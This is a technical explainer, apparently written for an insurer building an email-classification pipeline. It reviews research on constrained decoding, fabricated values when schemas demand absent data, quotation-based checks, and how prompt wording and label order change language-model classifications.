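Suppose a schema permits only two strings, "ax" and "by". The model's first character is "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", it writes "x" with probability 0.1. After "b", it writes "y" with probability 0.9.

| String | Model alone | Model alone, among valid strings | With step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
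| by | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| all invalid strings | 0.58 | | 0 |

Without the format constraint, the model is six times as likely to write "by" as "ax". The engine permits "a" because a valid string begins with it, then blocks everything except "x". This raises the probability of "x" after "a" from 0.1 to 1, so the output is "ax" with probability 0.6. If the software always picks the most likely token, the output is always "ax".

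If `by` is the correct answer, Nguyen and colleagues are right that masking has not made it less likely, because its probability rose from 0.36 to 0.40. Reddy and colleagues are also right that masking has distorted the model's preferences, because the wrong string is now more likely than `by`. Masking preserves the ranking of the permitted tokens at each step, but it can reverse the ranking of complete answers.

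This could happen to the insurer if a label takes more than one token. For example, a customer might ask about an invoice. The correct label is other, but the model's most likely reply is "invoice", which it writes as "in" and "voice". The only label that starts with "in" is injury, so the engine permits "in", then blocks "voice" and leaves "jury" as the only continuation. With the same probabilities as above, the record is labelled injury 60% of the time, though the model alone gave that label a probability of only 0.06.

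Whether masking reduces accuracy here depends on how answers are marked. A person reading the output might accept "invoice" as correct for the email, in which case the model is right with probability 0.90 without the mask (0.36 for "other" plus 0.54 for "invoice") and 0.40 with it. If only the insurer's labels count, masking raises accuracy from 0.36 to 0.40.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to prevent such reversals. It aims for the probabilities in the table's middle column, which are the model's probabilities for each complete valid string, renormalised once at the end. In the example, this gives `by` a probability of 0.86 and reduces the total distortion from 1.42 to 0.87, the smallest amount possible if every output has to be valid. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that sampling exactly from these probabilities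 is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate them by repeated sampling. For a field with five labels, the exact calculation is easy, because an operator with access to the model's probabilities can compute the probability of each complete label. Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's own ranking, which helps only if that ranking is right. If the correct answer were `ax`, the method would cut its probability from 0.60 to 0.14.

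### Does the loss come from the mask or the prompt?

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of describing the schema in the prompt. On MATH500, the description cost their six models at most 5.2 points. Adding the mask cost a further 9 to 28 points, and they conclude that masking is the main cause. But the unmasked figures count correct answers in any form. The paper's main results also give a strict score for prompting alone, which counts only answers that are both correct and valid:

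| Parameters (billions) | Schema in prompt: correct in any form | Schema in prompt: correct and valid | Masked: correct and valid | Draft, then masked: correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

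Under strict marking, the mask makes almost no difference on these problems, and for most of the models it helps slightly. That is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' proof. The disappointment is that masking does not rescue the many answers that were correct but unusable. The 7-billion model solved 71.2% of the problems in some form, and the mask turned the outputs into valid JSON, but only 43.6% were then correct. Drafting recovers part of the difference. (The agreement is not perfect everywhere. On GSM8K, the 14-billion model's strict score was 91.1% with prompting alone and 86.4% with the mask, so something besides the mask probably differed between those runs.)

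Lee and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the cause. They tested six open models and four commercial ones on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON and three other formats, and tried to recover the answer even when the format was invalid. Among the open models, asking for a format reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask accounted for only 1.6 of those points. Differences in marking may explain some of the disagreement with Reddy and colleagues. Lee and colleagues found that automatic comparison missed correct mathematics answers written in a different notation, which made the loss look larger, so they used a language model to judge whether answers were equivalent. The two groups also used different models.

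Asking for a format seems to make answers worse by changing how much working the model writes. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most, in either direction, and this held with and without a mask.

Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and did better on the logic puzzles than in free text. They also handled masked JSON well. But when OpenAI's engine enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the maths problems, often because it filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.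 Format effects may also be rarer than these experiments suggest. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found none in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Nearly all of these experiments use problems that take many steps of reasoning, and most use small models. Lee and colleagues expect a smaller effect on simple extraction, which would include copying a policy number from an email. Together with the film reviews and Tam and colleagues' classification results, this suggests that a schema will do little harm to the insurer's fields and label. The effect on the action is less certain, because recognising a duplicate claim may take several steps of comparison.

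### Reasoning before the answer

If the insurer wants the model to reason, the order of the fields matters, because each field can depend only on what comes before it. In Tam and colleagues' Last Letter test, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reason in every response. The reason therefore couldn't affect the answer, and the test in effect compared reasoning in prose with no reasoning. The insurer's record has no field for reasoning. If the insurer added one, it should put that field before the label and the action and enforce the order, because JSON mode leaves the order to the model.

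The reasoning can also take place outside the JSON. The model can write a full answer in prose and convert it in a second call, as in the experiments by Tam and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the second call by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then does the engine start masking. Many recent models can also produce hidden reasoning before their visible reply.

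A second call or hidden reasoning usually helps on reasoning tasks. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open models, a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. The benefit is smaller for stronger models. Nguyen and colleagues found that on GSM8K with masking, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 63.4% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 75.8% when it reasoned freely first. A newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 91.9% and 93.9%, respectively.

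But the label then depends on unconstrained text. If the draft concludes that a new claim repeats an old one, the record will probably be labeled close_duplicate, and every field will be valid. The step that writes the record is a poor safeguard against a bad draft. When Reddy and colleagues examined four models, this step corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts and lost between 16% and 27% of correct ones.

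Drafting also adds settings to the configuration. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Reddy and colleagues measured 29.2% accuracy on MATH500 when they limited the draft to 256 tokens and 35.0% when they allowed 2,048. An insurer that uses drafts would have to keep the drafting model, its prompt and its length limit fixed, and measure errors in the final record with those settings.

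## What happens when the schema demands a value the source lacks?

The maths problems and film reviews that researchers use to study format effects all have a correct answer that the format can hold. Customers' emails often leave something out. Suppose the insurer receives this message on 12 March 2026:

> Someone scraped my car outside the station. I took it to the garage on 9 March 2026 and they want 1,150 pounds for the repair. My policy number is M-204518.

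The customer's email gives the date of the garage visit but not the date of the damage. If the schema requires incident_date and allows only dates in that field, the engine blocks null, "unknown" and any other value that would mark the date as missing. The model must then write a date that the email doesn't support, so every schema-valid record is wrong. Even if the model gave null a probability of 0.95, renormalising would redistribute that probability among the dates. Nguyen and colleagues' proof about masking does not apply, because the schema blocks the right answer.

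A schema can require a field without forcing the model to supply a value the source lacks. In JSON Schema, a required field has to appear in the record, but the developer can allow null as its value. Null is an example of an escape value, a permitted value that indicates the answer is absent. In an enum, the developer might add insufficient_evidence to the list. A plain text field hardly needs an escape value because the model can write "not stated" in it, but date, number and enum fields don't allow that.

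This email also fails the insurer's condition that the message body states the facts, so the pipeline should detect this and pick route_to_human. A guard that checks only the record can easily catch a null date, but it can't tell an invented date from a real one.

### Fabricated, imported and corrupted values

A fabricated value is one that the model supplies although the source does not support it. For this email, 2 March would be a fabricated incident date. So would 9 March, because the customer gives it as the date of something else. Fabricated values can look quite ordinary. *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software* describes asking four free chatbots which software several published articles had used. For one review article that had used none, ChatGPT named R 3.3.0 and SAS 9.3, complete with version numbers. (The prompt supplied the articles'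 database numbers, so the chatbots may never have read the texts.)

An imported value is a true value that the model learned in training but the source does not contain. A customer might write that a named storm took the tiles off her roof, and the model might enter the storm's date. That date is probably right, though the tiles could have come off a day later. *The Structured Output Benchmark*, by Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, gives a possible example: the source called someone a "country music artist" and the model wrote "American country music artist". If the artist is American, a check against an encyclopedia would find no error. The insurer's competence claim, however, covers only values that the email states.

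A corrupted value is one that the source contains but the model alters. In one of the benchmark's meeting transcripts, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". An escape value would not have prevented this, because the transcript contained the answer.

### PhantomFill: one question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models the same unanswerable questions and varied only the answer format. Four models were commercial: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The other nine were open-weight models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters.

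The main test used 40 invented social-media posts. Each included engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Any concrete description was a fabrication, so a simple program could score the JSON answers. A language model scored the prose answers, and a second one agreed with it 93% of the time. As a control, Usman added three real replies to each post to also detect any model that always declined to answer.

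Each model answered in three formats: a few sentences of prose, JSON with an escape value for every field, and JSON with required fields and no escape values. The fields included the overall sentiment (an enum), a list of main themes with a minimum length, and a representative quotation. The prompt described the schema, but no engine enforced it in this part of the study. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication.

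| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
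| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in all 40 answers using a schema without escape values, and in none when the schema included them. Ten of the thirteen models invented one every time when the schema had no escape values. Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination, which is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5. But eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the schema cannot be the main cause of their failures. Escape values did little for them. Six still fabricated every time, and only Gemma 4 26B improved much.

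The low figures for Haiku and Opus in the last column come mostly from answers that broke the schema. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. A validator would reject such an answer, and the insurer could then send the email to a claims handler, as it should. Constrained decoding would block the prose, but Usman did not test the Claude models that way, so we don't know whether they would refuse in some other way or start inventing values.

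Usman tested five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding. Without escape values in the enums, they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. When the schema permitted an escape in every field, they fabricated in every trial. Usman puts the total at 203 trials, although five models with 40 trials each make 200. The models never used the escape for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, the three fields that decided whether an answer counted as a fabrication. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, while giving concrete answers in the other three.

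Usman infers from this pattern that the models were aware of the option and declined it wherever using it would have meant not giving an answer, but this is conjecture. The 12 cases show that these models can produce the escape value, but not why another token was more likely elsewhere. Perhaps a cheerful post makes "positive" a likely continuation and gives fewer cues about controversy. An experimenter could look for the cause by measuring the escape value's probability in each field or by changing the order of the fields. Usman also suggests that companies train models to treat schema compliance as a hard constraint and abstention as a soft preference. This is plausible, but the study contains no evidence about how any company trained its models.

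### Where a disclaimer fits

A second set of documents, closer to the insurer's mail, consists of 20 customer-support tickets that give the length of a phone call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 filled the enum for the customer's sentiment in all 20 cases, for example with "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It fabricated the list of complaints in 3 of the 20. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote in that field, which accepted any text, that no quote was available. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard, but these counts do not support that claim.

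The three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets in any format. When the schema had no way to mark a value as missing, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, and Opus returned its own small JSON object that gave the status as insufficient data. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled every field correctly. Sonnet's result doesn't carry over to every task, because the same model had invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials. The insurer's record consists almost entirely of fields that can't hold a disclaimer: a date, an amount, a label and an action. The policy number can't hold one either if it has to match a pattern.

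Prompt instructions were a weak substitute for an escape value. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. With required fields, four models, including GPT-5.5, fabricated as often as they did without these instructions. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field. The schema did not allow null, so an engine enforcing the schema would have blocked that answer. This part of the study had only 10 trials per model.

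PhantomFill is a preprint by one independent researcher and uses synthetic documents in English. In a cell with 40 trials, an observed rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 91%. Usman ran the commercial models through Codex and Claude Code, which are programming tools with their own hidden instructions. Usman argues that these instructions could only have weakened the effect, but an instruction to complete every task might have strengthened it. Most importantly, every question in the main test was unanswerable, so the results estimate how often a model invents a value when there is none, not how many of an insurer's emails lack one.

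### What happens when the value is there

Other benchmarks mostly ask for values that the documents contain. Singh and colleagues had 21 models fill schemas from Wikipedia passages, text that software had recognised in page images, and meeting transcripts. Most models produced schema-valid output for at least 96% of the Wikipedia records, but the best value accuracy was 83.0% for Wikipedia, 67.2% for the page images and 23.7% for the meetings. The scoring counts "First of December" as wrong when the reference answer is "December 1st", so these figures understate how often the content was right. The source always contains the answer, so the benchmark does not test what a model does when a value is missing. Interfaze-Beta, which placed sixth, is the benchmark makers' own product.

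In a comparison of three models on the meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed value accuracy by only -0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

A model can corrupt values even when it only has to copy them. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, ICML 2026) examines a travel assistant in commercial use. The model received a list of flights from a search service and had to present it to the user. Between 11% and 13% of the cells came out wrong, with altered times, shortened names or missing rows. The rate was about the same whether the model wrote a table, JSON, or JSON with a provider-enforced schema. When the software sent the list directly to the user's screen, every value was correct by construction because the model did not copy it. The insurer can do the same with any data its systems already hold. For instance, an email's arrival time is in its header, so the model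 should not have to reproduce it.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates two errors that a single accuracy score would merge. An omission occurs when the document has a value and the model leaves it out. A hallucination occurs when the human annotator recorded null and the model supplied a value. If a schema requires every field, the model can't leave one out, so an omission has to appear as null or a wrong value.

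Their headline results pool all kinds of error. Six commercial models passed only 4.6% of the field checks on 35 PDF documents, but 84% of those checks came from company reports with a 369-field schema, for which no model produced valid output. On loan contracts with a 13-field schema, the four models that could open such long files passed between 81% and 87% of the checks, which is a better guide to a record with five entries. Turning on the providers' enforced schemas reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the schema for résumés.

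### How often models invent values in ordinary documents

Studies of medical records and scientific papers report far lower fabrication rates than PhantomFill. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), the open model MedGemma 3 extracted facts from patients' notes. It supplied a value where the clinicians' reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic breast-cancer reports. The model reported an absent field as present in 21 of 864 cases (2.4%), typically where the report's wording was vague.

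The denominators make these rates look better than they are. The 1,063 cases in the bowel-disease study are all the possible combinations of variable and value, including many where the notes contained the answer. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* explains the issue. The model had to extract 38 attributes of each sensor from published papers, and it invented a median of 2.63% of them, or one in 38. The study could instead have divided by the number of attributes missing from the source paper, but that number differs from sensor to sensor. For the insurer, suppose 50 of 1,000 emails lack an incident date and the pipeline invents one for 20 of them. The fabrication rate is 2% across all emails but 40% across those that lack a date.

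Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used the second kind of denominator. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, partly with questions about things that the supplied documents never mentioned, or about optional details that a particular document left out. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models to between 5% and 7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model that could handle the length exceeded 10%. The best of these rates are still much lower than those of PhantomFill's open-weight models, but Roig included far larger models and did not impose a schema. Roig's questions also concerned definite facts, whereas PhantomFill's main test concerned an impression of a crowd, which a model might guess from the tone of the post. An incident date is a definite fact, so if the schema permits null,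 PhantomFill's results may overstate the insurer's risk.

Omissions can be a larger problem than fabrications in practice. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) studied data extraction from clinical trials and found that missing or incorrect values made up 91.4% of errors and fabrications only a small share. They tested models from 2024, so the proportions may have changed. MedGemma also returned nothing for three variables that the patients' notes contained, and two of those variables require clinical judgment.

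### Adding an escape value

If the schema accepts null for incident_date, the model can record the scraped car correctly, and a guard can send every record with a null date to a claims handler. But the model may still write 9 March, because the schema doesn't make null more likely than a date. PhantomFill's results for GPT-5.5 and the smaller models show that the use of null varies widely.

Enforcement can reduce that use further. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026; not the Lee of *The Format Tax*) gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean, each with ten software tools and the option None to choose from. When no tool suited the request, the models were clearly worse at choosing None under constrained decoding than when writing freely in four of the six combinations of model and language. The largest drop was 29.5 percentage points, and no combination clearly improved.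 The free answers could also include an explanation, so the two conditions differed in more than masking. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the answer after one line lowered the rate of choosing None by 20 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5.

An escape value also needs an exact definition. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used three differently worded prompts to ask GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it whether hospital discharge summaries documented various facts about a patient. The permitted values were yes, no and not_documented, where "no" meant that the summary explicitly ruled the fact out. Most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not_documented", so the models were fairly consistent about which facts were present, but much less consistent about whether the others were ruled out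 or just not mentioned. The study had no human reference, so it measured consistency, not accuracy. The insurer faces a similar decision about whether "last Tuesday" or "over the weekend" in an email counts as a date, and its instructions have to settle it. If these do count, conventional code should work out the date from the time the email arrived.

If the schema allows null, the model can also wrongly return it for an email that does state the date. A claims handler then loses some time, which is usually better than having a false date in a claim file.

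### Checking a quotation against the email

The insurer could add a field where the model must quote the words that give the incident date. Conventional code would then search the email for that exact string and check that the quoted date matches the one in the record. The table shows both checks applied to three wrong records of the scraped car.

| Date in record | Quotation in record | Quotation found in email? | Dates match? | Result |
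|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-03-02 | "on 2 March 2026" | No | Yes | Caught |
| 2026-03-02 | "Someone scraped my car" | Yes | No | Caught |
| 2026-03-09 | "on 9 March 2026" | Yes | Yes | Missed |

The checks would also catch the imported storm date, because the customer never wrote it, and a corrupted date that no longer matched its quotation. They would miss the garage visit because the quotation is genuine but misinterpreted. They also couldn't detect an omission, since a null value has no quotation to check.

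Exact matching rejects some genuine quotations, for instance when the model corrects a spelling mistake. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) lists rewritten evidence among the errors that prevent tracing a passage to its source. Its extraction pipeline found no supporting passage for 20.6% of the medical codes in hospital records, so an operator that requires a quotation may have to send many correct values to a person.

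Some developers therefore accept approximate matches. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted evidence from scientific papers, and software measured how similar each quotation was to the source. The software counted 7.7% of quotations as hallucinated when the similarity threshold was 80%, and 6.1% when it was 70%. Such thresholds are too loose for a date. The phrases "on 3 March 2026" and "on 8 March 2026" differ in one character out of 15, so they are 93% similar. The insurer could tolerate differences in spacing and capitals, but should require every digit to match.

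A person or a model has to read the sentence to catch the garage date. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes, first matches the quotation to the note and then has a language model judge whether the finding is clinically valid. This second check can catch misread evidence, but the operator then has to measure its error rate too. Neuse and colleagues left the judgment to clinicians, using software that showed the relevant passage beside each value. The clinicians were right 89% of the time when they corrected the model's output, compared with 68% when they searched the records themselves. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes. The study had only four participants, and its reference answers were imperfect.

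### Asking first whether the date is there

The pipeline could first ask the model whether the email says when the incident happened. The permitted answers are yes and no, so the true answer is always available. If the model answers no, the software writes null and never asks for a date. Neuse and colleagues used a related method. Their pipeline asked about cancer treatment, for example, only if an earlier step had found a history of cancer.

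For the scraped car, this works if the model answers no. If it mistakes the garage visit for the incident, it answers yes, and the next step asks for a date the email doesn't give. That step should therefore also allow null, although a model that has misread the email once will probably misread it again. PhantomFill's prose answers give a rough idea of which models could benefit. GPT-5.5 recognised that the evidence was missing in 39 of 40 cases, but most of the open-weight models didn't recognise this even in prose.

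When the model wrongly answers no, it omits a value, and a quotation check can't detect the omission. *VERGE* also checks negative answers against the whole note, because a lack of quoted evidence doesn't prove that a finding is absent. For dates, the insurer can use a simpler check: after a no, ordinary code can search the email for anything that looks like a date. The search would flag 9 March in this email, which does no harm because the email is going to a claims handler anyway. If the model overlooked the incident date in another email, the same search would point the handler to it.

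### Testing with emails that lack the value

If every email in a test set states its date, the test cannot measure how often the pipeline invents one. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. On one hardware platform, Roig measured similar overall accuracy for GLM 4.5 Air (91.2%) and Qwen3 Coder 480B (90.5%), but GLM made up answers to 3.4% of the questions about absent facts, while Qwen3 did so for 13.0%.

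The insurer can build a test from old emails by deleting only the incident date and leaving any other dates in place. It should run the original emails too, because a pipeline that always returned null would get every altered email right. Emails like the one about the scraped car are especially useful because they contain a plausible wrong answer. The test should also include emails from customers who forgot the date, since they may write differently from customers who gave it.

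The insurer could use such a test to estimate how often the pipeline makes this kind of error, though the test would not stop it from entering 9 March for this customer. The estimate requires enough emails without a date. If the pipeline invented no dates in 40 such emails, the true rate could still be as high as 9%.

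## How much does a label depend on how the prompt is written?

The label depends on scores that the model computes from the whole prompt, so the wording of the insurer's instructions, the order in which they list the labels and even the punctuation can affect it. Conventional code can check a date against the words of an email, but it has little to check a label against, because a customer with a burst pipe rarely writes "home".

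### How a prompt becomes a classifier

Before the software picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) sets out how to classify with these scores when each label is a single token. The software takes only the logits of the K labels, z_1 to z_K, and converts them to probabilities:

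```
p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

The classifier chooses the most probable label in the set. Masking all other outputs before the softmax gives the same label probabilities as renormalising over the labels afterwards. The margin is the chosen label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, and a new prompt changes the label if it makes this margin negative.

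Training fixes the decision rule of a conventional classifier such as a spam filter. With a language model, the developer writes part of the rule in the prompt. If the insurer renames "injury" to "harm", the software reads the score of a different token. Moving a label up the list, adding an example or separating the labels with line breaks instead of commas changes the text from which the model computes every score.

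Suppose a customer writes that another driver hit her car from behind and that her neck has hurt ever since. The email's content gives injury a logit of 2.1, motor 2.0, travel 1.0, other -1 and home -2, and the model adds 0.3 to whichever label comes first in the list. (These numbers are invented, and a real model's preference need not be a fixed amount.) Swapping two labels in the list then changes the answer:

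| Label | Probability with motor listed first | Probability with injury listed first |
|---|---|---|
| motor | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| injury | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| travel | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| home or other | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The email about the parked car would keep its label, because motor would lead by far more than 0.3.

### Findings from 2021 to 2024

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label others as positive or negative. With four examples, changing their order moved accuracy between 54.3%, close to guessing, and 93.4%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in ordinary text. On a test where 14 topics appeared equally often, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

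Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, replaces the input with something empty, such as "N/A", to reveal which labels the prompt favours. For one prompt with one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

```
corrected score of label k = p_k(input) / p_k("N/A")
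```

A review with a 58% probability of being positive would score 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so its label would change from positive to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that calibration improved accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples. A good order for one model could also be useless for another. With one order, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 51.6% when they replaced a GPT-2 model with a smaller one. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that it is still difficult to find orders that work well everywhere.

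Formatting alone could have an even larger effect. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the format of prompts containing a few examples and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced much of the sensitivity on multiple-choice questions to a bias toward particular option letters, and a smaller, less regular part to the options' positions in the list.

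Many of these experiments read the answer from the model's token probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first token's probabilities with the answers that models went on to write, and found that the two methods often gave different options. The first-token method also depended more on the prompt's format. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than first-token tests had suggested.

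### Were the early figures inflated?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when the software compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. (They also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

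The larger figures are harder for the insurer to dismiss. A mask also compares only the permitted answers, even when the model assigns them very little probability, as with the new-address email.

Average accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the science questions under all 12 templates. On 14% of the questions, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, although its average accuracy hardly changed. Across all six benchmarks, that share was 27%. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation, which is reasonable for ranking models on a benchmark but less so for labeling customer emails, where each answer affects a particular customer.

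### How often current models change their labels

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose label changes when someone alters the prompt without changing its meaning. Four studies from 2026 measured it on quite different tasks.

- Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, sorted bank customers' questions into 20 categories and shuffled the list of categories.
- Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten models grade sentences from film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reversed the numbering.
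- Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, classified rows of data tables and renamed or reordered the options. They compared ordinary language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text.
- Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and rotated the options through every position.

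| Study | Flip rates |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Jev 3.0%, Mercury Decide 3.7%, GPT-6 Luna 5.9%, Gemma 4 12B 7.7%, Qwen3-8B 17.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 8.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 10.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.0%, Llama 4 Maverick 19.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decision models Jev, Clef and Kev-27B 2–8%; Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B 14–30% |
| Hanna and Feng | GPT-4.1 mini 20.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 22.5%, Qwen2.5 7B 31.2%, Llama 3.1 8B 54.7% |

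The rows are not directly comparable. Hanna and Feng count a question as flipped if any rotation gives a different answer, which produces higher rates than a single shuffle. Reversing a numbered scale may also flip more answers than reordering a list of words.

Difficulty accounts for much of the variation. On the easier ARC-Challenge questions, Hanna and Feng's four models flipped on only 6% to 30%. GPT-6 Luna flipped on 5.9% of the bank questions and 27.7% of a set of harder exam questions. The number of labels matters too. Huang and colleagues measured a flip rate for Qwen3-8B of 4.7% with two categories and 17.0% with 20. They also asked the model about each category separately to estimate its certainty independently of order. Shuffling changed 7% of the answers when the model was almost certain, and more than a third when its leading category had a probability below 0.8.

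The insurer has five labels and mostly clear emails, so it can expect a rate towards the low end. In *Maya a1* (2026), a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters sorted 58 tickets into three classes and never changed its answer when the options rotated. With so few tickets, the true rate could still be around 5%. The insurer's flips would probably come mostly from emails like the one about the neck pain, where two labels are plausible.

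More capable models tend to flip less often. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found a correlation of about -0.95 between capability and flip rate across 18 models that process both images and text. The paper presents this as a description of those models, not a general law, because many of them are related and both measures come from the same trials. But capable models can still flip. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI's decision model, changed 23% of its row classifications, and at least 92% of those flips were to the option that now came first. It always gave the same answer when they resent an identical request, so a test that only repeated the prompt would have found no flips.

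Reasoning before answering can make a model's labels more stable or less stable. When Hanna and Feng told GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering the MMLU questions, its flip rate fell by 7.2 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 7.3. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but its flip rate hardly changed. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a test of social bias with two answer options, turning reasoning off reduced a 9-billion-parameter model's flip rate from 40–67% to 18–27%, depending on the category of question. A long chain of reasoning may give a small prompt change more chances to alter the answer, but neither study establishes the cause.

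A model can change its label even when the prompt stays the same, so prompt sensitivity can only be measured against that baseline. Wang and colleagues also ran their models with random sampling and sent the same prompt twice. GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its labels between identical runs and 10% when the numbering was reversed. For four of the ten models, including Grok 4.3, they could not distinguish the effect of reversing the numbering from random variation.

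The layout of the input also affects the label. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same table rows as lists, sentences or JSON, and each alternative changed 12% to 21% of every model's classifications. The insurer makes a similar choice when it decides how to present an email's subject line, sender and body.

### Conclusions drawn from many labels

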